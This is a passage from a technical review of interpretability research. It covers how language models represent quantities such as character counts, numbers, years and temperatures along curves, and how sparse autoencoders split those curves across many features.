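T-Tech's evidence is correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B by intervention in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They measured how many characters too early the model broke a line. Removing the curve's three main dimensions at layer 5 raised the average error for 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They had also trained three probes to read the count as a position on a helix, but removing those probes' directions made little difference for lines of up to 150 characters.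 As with truth, a model need not rely on the directions that work well for reading a concept.

Todd and colleagues then trained small sets of extra weights to move the activations towards an ideal helix, without training on where the lines should break. For comparison, they trained other versions on different targets.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.5 |
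| Correct next tokens | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix, along the probes' directions | 7.3 |
| Correct count, along a single probe's direction | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix, in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the curve's three main dimensions | 13.2 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, but training a single direction to give the correct count worked almost as well. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from making the count clearer, and the helix shape adds little. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error from 13.5 to 12.9, so the training must also have changed other parts of the activations.

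Llama's curve also looks like a helix only over a limited range. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the probes' readings for counts of 20 to 150. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300, it explained only 18%, because the curve did not make a second turn. T-Tech had found that the curve completes a turn about every 155 characters in its stronger models, close to the 150-character line length in its test. The apparent helix may therefore depend partly on the range of counts researchers choose to average.

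### How typical is counting?

Models seem to use this mechanism for more than line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 responded increasingly strongly as the sentence neared its end, each over a different but overlapping range.

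The same heads also worked when the prompt didn't state a length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would be equally long. When Dunefsky and colleagues copied the activations at the closing marks of shorter strings into the prompt, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The heads' queries and keys lay on two curves, aligned so that each position matched the corresponding target length, much as in Haiku. In ordinary text, the heads were also active near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles and in tables made of text characters.

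However, all of these tasks involve counting towards a limit. Gurnee and colleagues chose line breaking because models do it well and often, and they suspect that this is why the mechanism was so clear. Earlier work had found that predicting line breaks was among the 400 main skills of even the smallest Pythia model. Character count is an ordered quantity that researchers can compute exactly and vary at will, which isn't possible for a concept such as sycophancy. Because almost every token has a character count, the model is less likely to store other concepts in the same dimensions. Removing the subspace for a rarer concept might damage unrelated information too.

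Even within line breaking, the geometric description covers only part of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate, and they used features alone to explain how it arrives at the word "aluminum". A model can also have a clear curve without using it, as some models do when they compare two numbers.

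## Comparing two numbers: a curve is present and a line is used

Language models seem to represent numbers on a curve made of several circles, and there is good evidence that they use the circles to add. But when one model picks the larger of two numbers, it mostly uses a single straight direction, even though the same activations clearly contain a curve.

### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They first ran GPT-J on single numbers and examined its activations after the first layer. For numbers up to 99, the first principal component of these activations rose roughly linearly with the number. The activations also contained patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already reported such periodic patterns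 in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*.

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the straight line and the repeating patterns in one formula:

activation for a = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix, fitted by regression, that maps these nine terms into activation space. With one period T, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which circles an axis while moving along it. With four periods, a number has a position on four circles as well as on the axis. For example, 23 lies at 108° on the circle with period 10, together with 3 and 83, and at 82.8° on the circle with period 100.

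To test the formula, the researchers gave GPT-J an addition problem and replaced the activation at the first number with the activation the formula predicts for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer the new number would give. They repeated the test on other tasks, and compared the helix with the real activation, the circles alone and the main PCA directions.

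| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation, and the circles alone had 82%, so the axis contributed little. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula does not succeed just because it has many terms. In the last three tasks, the helix did worse than PCA, so the activations may contain further structure that these tasks use and the formula does not capture.

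### Adding by rotation

If a model represents numbers as angles, it can add them by rotating. On the circle with period 10, 23 is at 108° and 17 is at 252°. The angles add up to 360°, the position of 0, which is the last digit of 40. On the circle with period 100, 82.8° + 61.2° = 144°, the position of 40. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained on modular addition.

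In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. In some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 PCA directions did. The model kept about 75% of its performance when fitted combinations of waves replaced the inputs of the most important neurons.

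The step they could not find is the rotation itself. To add two angles, a network could use the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

but Kantamneni and Tegmark were unable to isolate this calculation in the model. They show that helices go in and a helix comes out, which leaves several possible mechanisms in between. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists competing accounts, in which models represent numbers digit by digit or along a line, or add with a collection of heuristics. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, which compute sums on circles in base 10, support the view that circles matter for addition.

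### One direction changes the answer

Most of these circles help little in finding the larger of two numbers. On the circle with period 10, 39 and 49 share one position and 41 and 31 share another, but 39 is smaller than 41 while 49 is larger than 31. The axis puts all numbers in order. Comparing numbers is therefore a good test of which part of a curved representation a model uses.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, compares numbers. The prompt gave one solved example and then asked for the maximum of two two-digit numbers. Qwen answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different numbers. The researchers recorded activations on 2,000 prompts, made from 1,000 random pairs in both orders. They chose pairs with different first digits because Qwen reads and writes numbers one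 digit at a time, so the first digit of its answer shows which of the two numbers it gave.

After layer 13, the activations for the first number form a curve when plotted along their first and third principal components. Nobody has shown that this curve is the helix found in GPT-J, where each of these numbers is a single token.

The researchers then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction that controls the answer. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it produces the answer a researcher has specified. It found a direction, u, along which a number's position rises roughly with its logarithm, so the step from 10 to 20 is about as long as the step from 40 to 80.

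One test patched the position along u from a prompt with 99 and 61 into a prompt with 12 and 61. Qwen's answer changed from 61 to 12. The patch made Qwen treat the first number as the larger one, but Qwen still copied the digits from the second prompt. So at this stage the activations determine where the larger number is, and the model looks up its value afterwards.

The researchers counted how often a patch produced the predicted answer in 400 new examples, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. Patching u succeeded 94% of the time, but patching the whole activation at the same place succeeded only 7% of the time. The whole activation also contains other information about the number, and some answers were mixtures. For example, when the researchers patched from 96 into a prompt with 20 and 46, Qwen answered 26.

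Such a large gap is also a reason for caution. Makelov and colleagues objected to subspace patching because a chosen direction can activate a mechanism that normal inputs don't, and such a direction could have a much larger effect than the whole activation. A second training run found nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.99), so u is at least not an accident of one run. The next steps in the computation are better evidence that Qwen normally uses a line.

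### Two numbers in one plane

A language model reads from left to right, so Qwen cannot compare the numbers before it reaches the second one. In layer 14, one attention head attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies information about it to the second number's position. The activation there is then approximately

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are fixed directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a position along its direction.

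Suppose that v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and that both functions are the logarithm to base 2, so that 2 becomes 1 and 8 becomes 3. The pair 2 and 8 gives

x = 1 · (1, 0) + 3 · (0, 1) = (1, 3)

and the pair 8 and 2 gives (3, 1). Equal numbers lie on the diagonal, where both coordinates are the same. This is the dividing line, and the dot product with (1, −1) shows which side a point is on. It is −2 for the first pair, where the second number is larger, and 2 for the second pair.

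A patch can move a point across the line. If a researcher replaces the first coordinate of (1, 3) with 4, the value for 16, the point becomes (4, 3) and the first number counts as the larger. Qwen would then answer 2, as it answered 12 in the real test.

The two numbers need separate directions, as the remaining space and the next token's length do in line breaking. If they shared one direction, the activation would contain only their sum, which here is 4 in either order. In Qwen, v₁ and v₂ are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08. The original direction u is much more closely aligned with v₂ than with v₁, so the attention head moves the first number onto a new direction when copying it.

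Hindupur and colleagues tested each part of this account by patching. In the table, "first number changed" means the two prompts differed only in their first number.

| What they patched | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94% | not tested |
| Whole activation after layer 13, at the first number | 7% | not tested |
| v₁, in the attention head's output | 46% | 0% |
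| v₂ | 0% | 79% |
| v₁ and v₂, as two separate patches | 68% | 89% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, before the neurons of layer 14 | 81% | 95% |
| Whole activation after layer 14 | 83% | 99% |
| One direction after layer 15 | 100% | 66% |

Patching only the plane, which spans two of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, worked almost as well as patching the whole activation. This close match makes it stronger evidence than the result for u. It also depends less on DAS, since v₂ is the first principal component of the activations at the second number.

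These percentages count an answer as correct if its first digit is correct. Requiring the whole number to match hardly changes them for the plane, but for the full patch with the second number changed, accuracy falls from 99% to 12%, again because the digits get mixed up. For instance, after a patch from 70 into a prompt with 55 and 33, Qwen answered 30.

The researchers also set the two coordinates directly, using the average positions of chosen numbers. Qwen's preference for the first or second number changed across the plane much as the dividing line predicts.

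### How the neurons read the plane

One dot product would be enough to find the larger number in this plane, but Qwen uses two layers of neurons. The researchers estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in layers 14 and 15 contributed to the effect of patching the plane. They ranked the neurons once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were in the top 20 of both rankings. When the researchers held these twelve at their original values, patching the plane had much less effect.

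Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation, one of which passes through a gate that can shut the neuron off. A neuron can therefore be active in only one region of the plane. Some of the six neurons in layer 14 detect that the numbers are in a certain range or close together, and others compare them only within a limited range. The six neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. Across the whole range, several of them are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is. They write the result along a single direction, the last one in the table.

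Even an accurate description of the curve in layer 13 would not have revealed this mechanism. A researcher who knew about the curve and how Claude handles line breaks might reasonably have expected Qwen to rotate one curve onto another. The straight dividing line is also easy to over-interpret, because a probe can read the answer from the plane in one step, while the model computes it by combining several local comparisons.

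With three numbers, Qwen seems to compute whether each new number is the largest so far and store the result as a yes or no. For 40, 70 and 20, the results would be yes, yes, no, and the last "yes" marks the maximum. In layer 20, an attention head at the end of the prompt attends to the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may locate the last "yes", but they have not worked out how the head does this. The evidence is also weaker than for two numbers. Patches seldom changed the answer, so the researchers had to measure shifts in the scores instead.

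### Limits of the comparison result

All this evidence comes from one model and one operation. The numbers in each prompt had the same number of digits, and in the patching tests they were more than 10 apart, so those tests left out the hardest comparisons. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered concepts that do not repeat, which excludes weekdays.

Their patches show that changing a direction or a plane is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the direction or plane is necessary, because other parts of the network might do the same job if it were removed. DAS can also find shortcuts. With 16 training examples, it found a direction that worked every time on those examples but only 69% of the time on new ones, so the researchers used 128. The attention head and the twelve neurons make a shortcut less likely but don't rule it out.

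Quantities with units seem to work differently. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model that converted both quantities to a common scale could compare them as Qwen2.5 compares plain numbers. The relevant quantity would be the difference between their logarithms:

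log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04

where 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of the two units in metres. The result is slightly negative, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other. Across all metric lengths, the difference between the two lengths on this scale explained 69% of the variance, while two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. For lengths within 0.2 of each other, the difference explained only 2% and the cues 76%. This is partly because the difference hardly varies among such close pairs. But the cues also predict systematic errors when they disagree, as they do for 110 cm and 1.2 m, and changing the activations along directions for the two cues shifted the answers as expected.

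### An audit of arithmetic shapes

Qwen's comparison is a single case. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested many shapes in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied, to see how often a model uses a shape that is visible in its activations. The tests covered 108 concepts, such as digits, carries and partial products, in addition and multiplication of numbers up to 99. All activations came from the final "=" sign, in five layers of each model. Repeating the analysis with each of two adjustments to the activations brought the total to 4,860 combinations of model, layer, concept and adjustment.

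The researchers applied four criteria:

- **Decodability.** The average activation must vary with the concept's value more than it does when the values are shuffled. Without adjustments, 89% of combinations passed.
- **Shape.** A named shape, such as a line, circle or helix, must explain the activations better than a smooth curve without repetition. The minimum lead is 5 nats, which means that the data are about 150 times as probable under the named shape.
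- **Ownership.** The shape must belong to the concept itself and not to a related one. To test this, the researchers remove the directions of related concepts, which they listed in advance, and fit the shape again.
- **Causal use.** Replacing the part of the activation along the shape's directions with its average must change the score of the correct answer by at least 0.5 logits more than the same change along random directions.

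The audit determined ownership for 1,330 combinations, and only 46 of these passed all four criteria. To count towards the 46, a shape had to meet a stricter standard that included stable results and accurate predictions for held-out data, and 419 combinations met it. Only 253 owned their shapes, and about 42% passed the causal test. If these three tests were independent, about 33 combinations would pass them all. The total is therefore low mostly because each test is hard to pass.

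Whenever one shape was clearly best in the audit, it was either a torus, which combines two circles, or a helix whose radius changes with the value, which Kumar and colleagues call a ribbon. This refines the helix account but doesn't directly test Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula, because the only helix among the candidates had one period instead of their four.

### Inherited shapes

In the other 1,077 combinations, the shape was inherited, meaning that related concepts could account for it. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. An answer ends in 1 if the product of the last digits is 1, 21 or 81, so the average activation for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the average activations for those three products. If the products lie on a curve, the answer digits will form some shape too, even if the model has no separate representation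 of them. In that case, removing the directions for the products also removes the shape for the answer digits.

For a concept like this, the arithmetic almost determines the test's result. None of the 217 combinations for answer digits and carries was found to own its shape, and this reflects the test as much as the models.

A shape counts as owned only if its lead over the smooth curve grows when the related concepts are removed. If the lead shrinks, the shape counts as inherited, even if the lead remains large. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal may delete some of the concept's own directions, and that a related concept missing from the list could make an inherited shape look owned.

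One combination that passed every test was the sum of the two tens digits at layer 20 of GPT-J (for 23 + 17, this is 2 + 1 = 3). Removing the directions for the two digits took away 70% of the variance, but the ribbon's lead grew from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. Replacing the part of the activation along the ribbon's directions with its average reduced accuracy by 35.5 percentage points.

An inherited shape can still affect the answer. Inherited shapes passed the causal test about as often as owned ones (42% versus 41%). A model may well use the curve for the products to find the last digit of the answer, and a researcher who probed for that digit would see the effect and attribute it to the wrong concept.

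The causal test removes all of a shape's directions at once, up to five of them, and never moves an activation along the shape. A curve like the one in Qwen would have passed this test, because removing every direction also removes the line that the model uses. So even for the 46 combinations that met all four criteria, the audit does not show whether the model uses the whole ribbon or torus or only one direction within it.

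## Years, temperatures and rhymes: what dictionaries do to curves

Researchers who plot a curve know which concept they varied. An SAE doesn't have that information, and it has to reconstruct the curve from dictionary vectors that each point in one fixed direction. An accurate reconstruction can still split the curve across many features whose labels don't describe it.

### Distance along a curve

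A plot shows which values are neighbours, but not whether distances along the curve mean anything. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out when they do. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the number of years between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

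cosine similarity ≈ 1 − a · d²

Here a is a positive constant. Two vectors of length 1 lie √(2 − 2 · cosine similarity) apart, which in this case is about √(2a) · d. Every short step in the concept is therefore stretched by the same factor in activation space. Longer paths are made up of short steps, so the length of the curve between two values is proportional to their distance in the concept. This holds even if similarity over long distances follows no simple rule, as with character counts, where it falls and then rises again.

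Modell and colleagues tested the idea on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and on dates and colours in OpenAI's text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. To measure distance along a curve, they linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and took the shortest route through the links. The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. The researchers therefore replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is about four times as long as the step from 1909 to 1919. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale. For dates, the correlation with distances on an ordinary yearly cycle was 0.97. The evidence that colours follow a wheel of hues was weaker.

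The logarithmic scale was a second attempt, and any curve can be made to fit with some rescaling of the values, so the result is persuasive only because such a simple scale was enough. For the text embeddings, the researchers also had to discard all but the first few principal components to get a match, although the discarded ones showed structure too.

### Finding a curve among other concepts

GPT-2's years were easy to plot because an SAE had already separated them from the rest of the activation. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* introduces the Manifold Probe, which looks for a curve directly in activations that also contain other concepts.

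An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year z in which a song came out, and predicts it from the activation x. The Manifold Probe chooses the target as well. It searches for a function f and weights w that minimise the average of

(f(z) − w · x − b)²

The function must be smooth, and it must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. After finding the best function, the probe looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression finds the direction uₖ in which activations move as each function fₖ changes. The estimated curve is

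f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + … + f_d(z)u_d

As with truth, the vectors for reading (w) and the vectors for adding (u) are different objects.

The method assumes that everything else in the activation is unrelated to the concept. The activations for one year then average to that year's point on the curve plus a constant. This assumption is somewhat doubtful for release dates. If most disco songs come from the 1970s, the probe may treat part of the model's representation of disco as part of its representation of time.

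The paper applies the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The first function was close to the year itself, which an ordinary probe would have found too. The top five functions, after a rotation to make them easier to interpret, roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, but their R² on new titles was only 0.34 to 0.44. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions picked out single states.

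A straight line could not support such readings, because a linear reading that rises from the 1960s to the 1970s keeps rising into the 1980s. On a curve with coordinates z and z², the reading 1 − z² is highest in the middle. Modell and colleagues suggest this as a reason for a network to represent concepts along curves, since the next layer can then compute more functions of the concept with a single dot product.

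The steering test added points from a three-dimensional version of the curve to the activation at the end of each title, then asked Llama for the release year. Up to about layer 15, this made years near the target more likely, but from layer 20 on it had no effect. Llama remained about as likely to answer with a valid year, except when the target was in the 1950s. The test didn't compare the curve with a straight line, so it shows that the curve's directions affect the answer but not whether its curvature does. For large models, the probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples.

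### Activations as sums of curves

Bhalla and colleagues asked what SAEs do with such curves. Their model writes each activation as

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

where each p is a point on the manifold of one active concept. For "It was 30 degrees on Tuesday", one point would lie on a temperature curve and another on the weekday circle. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

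Each manifold can be described by how many numbers it takes to specify a position on it and how many dimensions it spans. A circle and a helix each take one number, but the circle spans two dimensions and the helix spans three. An SAE reconstructs manifolds by adding vectors with fixed directions, so the number of dimensions a manifold spans determines how many vectors the SAE needs.

Bhalla and colleagues measured nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, age, colour, years, formality and political leaning, and steered the model along some of them. For temperature, they used prompts like "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is" and moved the activation through the average activations for successive temperature ranges. The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. They did not compare this path with a straight line from the coldest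 average to the hottest, although Wurgaft and colleagues had made a similar comparison for weekdays.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Suppose the temperatures from freezing to hot lie on a quarter of a circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). One SAE might use two features whose dictionary vectors are those two endpoints. Both features would be active at every temperature between the endpoints, and their strengths would be the point's two coordinates. Bhalla and colleagues call this compact capture, which means that a small, fixed group of features can reconstruct every point on the curve, using no more features than the number of dimensions the curve spans.

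Another SAE might have nine features, each pointing at the middle of its own 10° stretch of the arc and active only there. This is called shattering, and it leaves an error of at most sin 5°, or about 9%, of the vector's length. In dilution, several features are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

| | Compact capture | Shattering | Dilution |
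|---|---|---|---|
| Features for the arc | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Active at one temperature | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total strength in the middle of the arc | 1.41 | 1 | About 1 |
| Where one feature is active | Almost everywhere | A ninth of the arc | Up to a third of the arc |

The sparsity rules discourage capture. A penalty on total strength favours the nine features over the two, and a limit on the number of active features favours using one at a time.

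Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary that reconstructs a curve accurately must capture it. If the curve spans k dimensions, the dictionary must contain k vectors that span the same subspace. The absolute cosine between any two vectors in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.2 for a helix. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with a more powerful search. A dictionary that tiles a curve finely can't meet the cosine condition, because vectors 10° apart have a cosine of 0.98. The theorem therefore describes a dictionary that would capture curves, but doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

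To see what training does produce, they built artificial activations from eight types of known shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each type and placed the resulting 48 shapes in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations, varying the number of features active at a time from 3 to 25.

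For each shape, they selected the few dictionary vectors that fitted it best, switched off all other features, and measured how well the selected ones rebuilt the shape's part of the activation. With very few active features, the SAEs broke the shapes into pieces. With more, small groups of features captured the shapes, and with many more, the shapes were spread across redundant features.

The capture score peaked at around four active features, or one per shape. The eight types of shape span 2.6 dimensions on average, so four shapes together would need ten or eleven features, and the peak probably falls short of full capture for most shapes. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because all 48 shapes together span 126 dimensions and would just fit into the space without superposition, whereas a language model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions.

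Adding curves together causes a different problem for SAEs such as SpaDE, which rebuild an activation as a weighted average of reference points. An ordinary SAE can add a temperature to a weekday, so it would need only 17 directions for ten temperature ranges and seven weekdays. SpaDE would need a reference point for each of the 70 combinations, such as a cold Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues prove that these points can't lie close to the temperature curve, because each one also contains a weekday. They conclude that SAEs like SpaDE can describe the combined shape but can't separate the curves that produced it.

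### Five types of SAE on one layer

The main experiment used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE (ReLU with a sparsity penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 66,000 features. The main analysis was meant to include only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

The researchers repeated the test of selecting the best-fitting features for each concept. The reconstruction kept improving as they added features, and levelled off only at a number well beyond the dimensions each curve spans. A handful of features would have been enough if the SAEs had captured the curves. The researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute curves.

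The standard is slightly too strict. As in the compass example, a full circle spans two dimensions but needs three vectors, because strengths can't be negative. The selection method may also inflate the count. It picks features by the direction of their vectors, so it can pick one that fits the curve well but is rarely active on it. The published result also averages over concepts and SAE types, which could hide a type that comes closer to capture. These objections affect the size of the gap more than its existence, since the plots of individual features also show tiling.

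Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature curve with a feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" active at one end and a feature for extreme heat active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that the model has a scale running from cold to hot.

The features for years are less like tiles. In most SAEs, some features respond to the last digit of the year, so one might be active for 1907, 1917 and 1927. Others carry information about the decade. Covering twenty decades this way takes only 30 features, one for each decade and one for each digit, while one feature per year would take 200. But a feature for years ending in 7 covers scattered points along the curve, so anyone who expected each feature to cover a single stretch would misread it.

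The ten-year pattern resembles the circle of period 10 that other researchers found for numbers, but tokenization may explain it more simply. Llama 3 splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so "1917" becomes "191" and "7". Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at the last token, so some of these features may just detect which digit that token contains.

Tiling could also leave fewer features for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues modelled an SAE that divides its features among concepts to minimize total loss. In their model, rarer concepts contribute less to the loss, and each extra feature for a curve brings a smaller improvement. If those improvements shrink more slowly than concept frequencies do, the SAE keeps adding features to the curve. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features used so many on a single common curve that it found only 3 million concepts.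 Whether real SAEs behave this way is unknown, though the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku did not.

### A rhyme in 23 pieces

Goodfire's clearest example of a scattered curve is one it found in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end.

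Goodfire also published the automatic labels of the 23 SAE features that rebuild this curve. One label describes the token "Horde", especially in games or fantasy, another describes "Corporate" in titles and headings, and others describe words that begin with "Port", "Mor" or "Sor". None mentions rhyme or sound in general. Goodfire describes the features as small and apparently unrelated pieces.

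Seventeen of the 23 labels concern a word or fragment that contains "or", and five seem unrelated to the rest, including one for triangles and one for the boundaries between XML tags. Someone who read all 23 would probably notice the shared "or", but they could not learn from the list that the model places these words in order, or that "car" and "wire" belong to the same scale. They would also have to know which 23 features to read together out of tens of thousands. Goodfire reports no test of whether the model uses the curve, for example when it writes verse.

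### Grouping features by when they are active

To recover a curve from an SAE, a researcher has to find the features that together represent it. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar dictionary vectors, which led them to the circles for weekdays and months. But vector similarity is an unreliable guide in general. The two features that capture the temperature arc are perpendicular, and the tiles at its opposite ends are 80° apart.

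Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which features are active together. They reduce each feature to s = +1 when it is active and s = −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The model gives each pattern of active features a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how features i and j affect each other's chances. If all other features stay the same, switching on feature j multiplies the odds that feature i is active by e^(4J). A coupling of 0.5 makes feature i about seven times as likely in terms of odds, and a coupling of −0.5 makes it about seven times less likely.

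The coupling excludes indirect connections because it holds the other features fixed. For example, features for sunscreen and airports might often be active together only because both accompany a feature for holidays. They would then have a high correlation but zero coupling.

The signs of the couplings depend on how the features cover a curve. Features that capture a curve are active together, so their couplings are positive. When an SAE shatters a curve, each feature is active without the others, so the couplings are negative. Dilution produces a mix of positive and negative couplings. The method therefore groups features by the size of their couplings, whatever the sign, and then uses PCA to check whether the strengths of the features in each group form a low-dimensional shape.

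Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring which features belong together, using the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature). Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the concepts most clearly. Ordinary correlation and similarity between dictionary vectors did not separate them. Nine features are a small sample, and this test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

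They then applied the method to a BatchTopK SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political leaning. It also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this as a way of generating hypotheses, and don't report testing whether Llama uses that curve.

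Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features "a workaround, not a solution". Some features respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the pattern of activity, and diluted curves don't form clean groups. The researchers want new methods designed from the start to find curved or multidimensional objects. Block-sparse featurizers, which use small subspaces as their units, are one attempt at this.

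### Does curvature explain the failures of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts help explain three known problems with SAEs: dictionaries that change from one training run to the next, weak steering, and misleading labels. Most of them work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in both SAEs and newer interpretability methods. It has used SAE features to detect personal information in a product for the Japanese company Rakuten, and it is also developing new architectures to find curves. The explanation would make those architectures more attractive, so it matters which parts of it the researchers tested.

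They argue that a curve has many equally good tilings, so they expect different runs to find different ones. Their only experiment on this compared different types of SAE, not repeated runs of one type. The dictionary vectors matched poorly across types, and so did their activity on random text, but their patterns of activity on inputs from a single curve matched well. This supports the idea that SAEs can capture a curve in similar ways even when their features differ, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between runs comes from curves.

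The evidence from repeated runs is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues call the argument complementary to their finding that unstable features share a reproducible subspace, but they did not test whether that subspace contains curves. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mention a "substring" 39% of the time, versus 11% for stable ones. Most of the rhyme features have labels of this kind, but the year and temperature features fit the pattern less well.

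Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M from different random starts, and measured how close each dictionary vector was to its ten nearest neighbours. Features with close neighbours were more likely to reappear in other runs, and crowding alone predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.82. They had expected crowded features to be unstable, because an SAE could rotate a crowded set of vectors, such as those that tile a curve, without losing accuracy.

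A crowded feature could easily have a close match in another run that isn't the same feature, so Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The activity of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, and the correlation was highest in the most crowded regions. Second-best matches were almost uncorrelated. These results count against rotation as the general explanation for instability, but rotation may still explain the instability of some concepts, because the test didn't identify which crowded features belonged to curves.

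The argument about steering is that a single feature points along one local direction, so adding it pushes the activation off the curve. The weekday experiments make this plausible, since straight paths between distant days produced jumps and unrelated tokens, but Bhalla and colleagues did not compare steering with single features to steering along the same curve. Adding a difference of averages also moves the activation in a straight line, yet methods of this kind have often steered better than SAE features. Curvature alone can't explain that difference, and a poor choice of features may matter more.

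The best-supported argument is that accurate labels for single features can miss a larger order among them. The temperature and rhyme examples show this, and T-Tech found it independently with character counts in open models. Nobody has yet measured how often it happens across a whole dictionary, or whether labels for groups of features predict a model's behaviour better than labels for single features.

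## Curves, arches and pretzels: decomposing vision models into small subspaces

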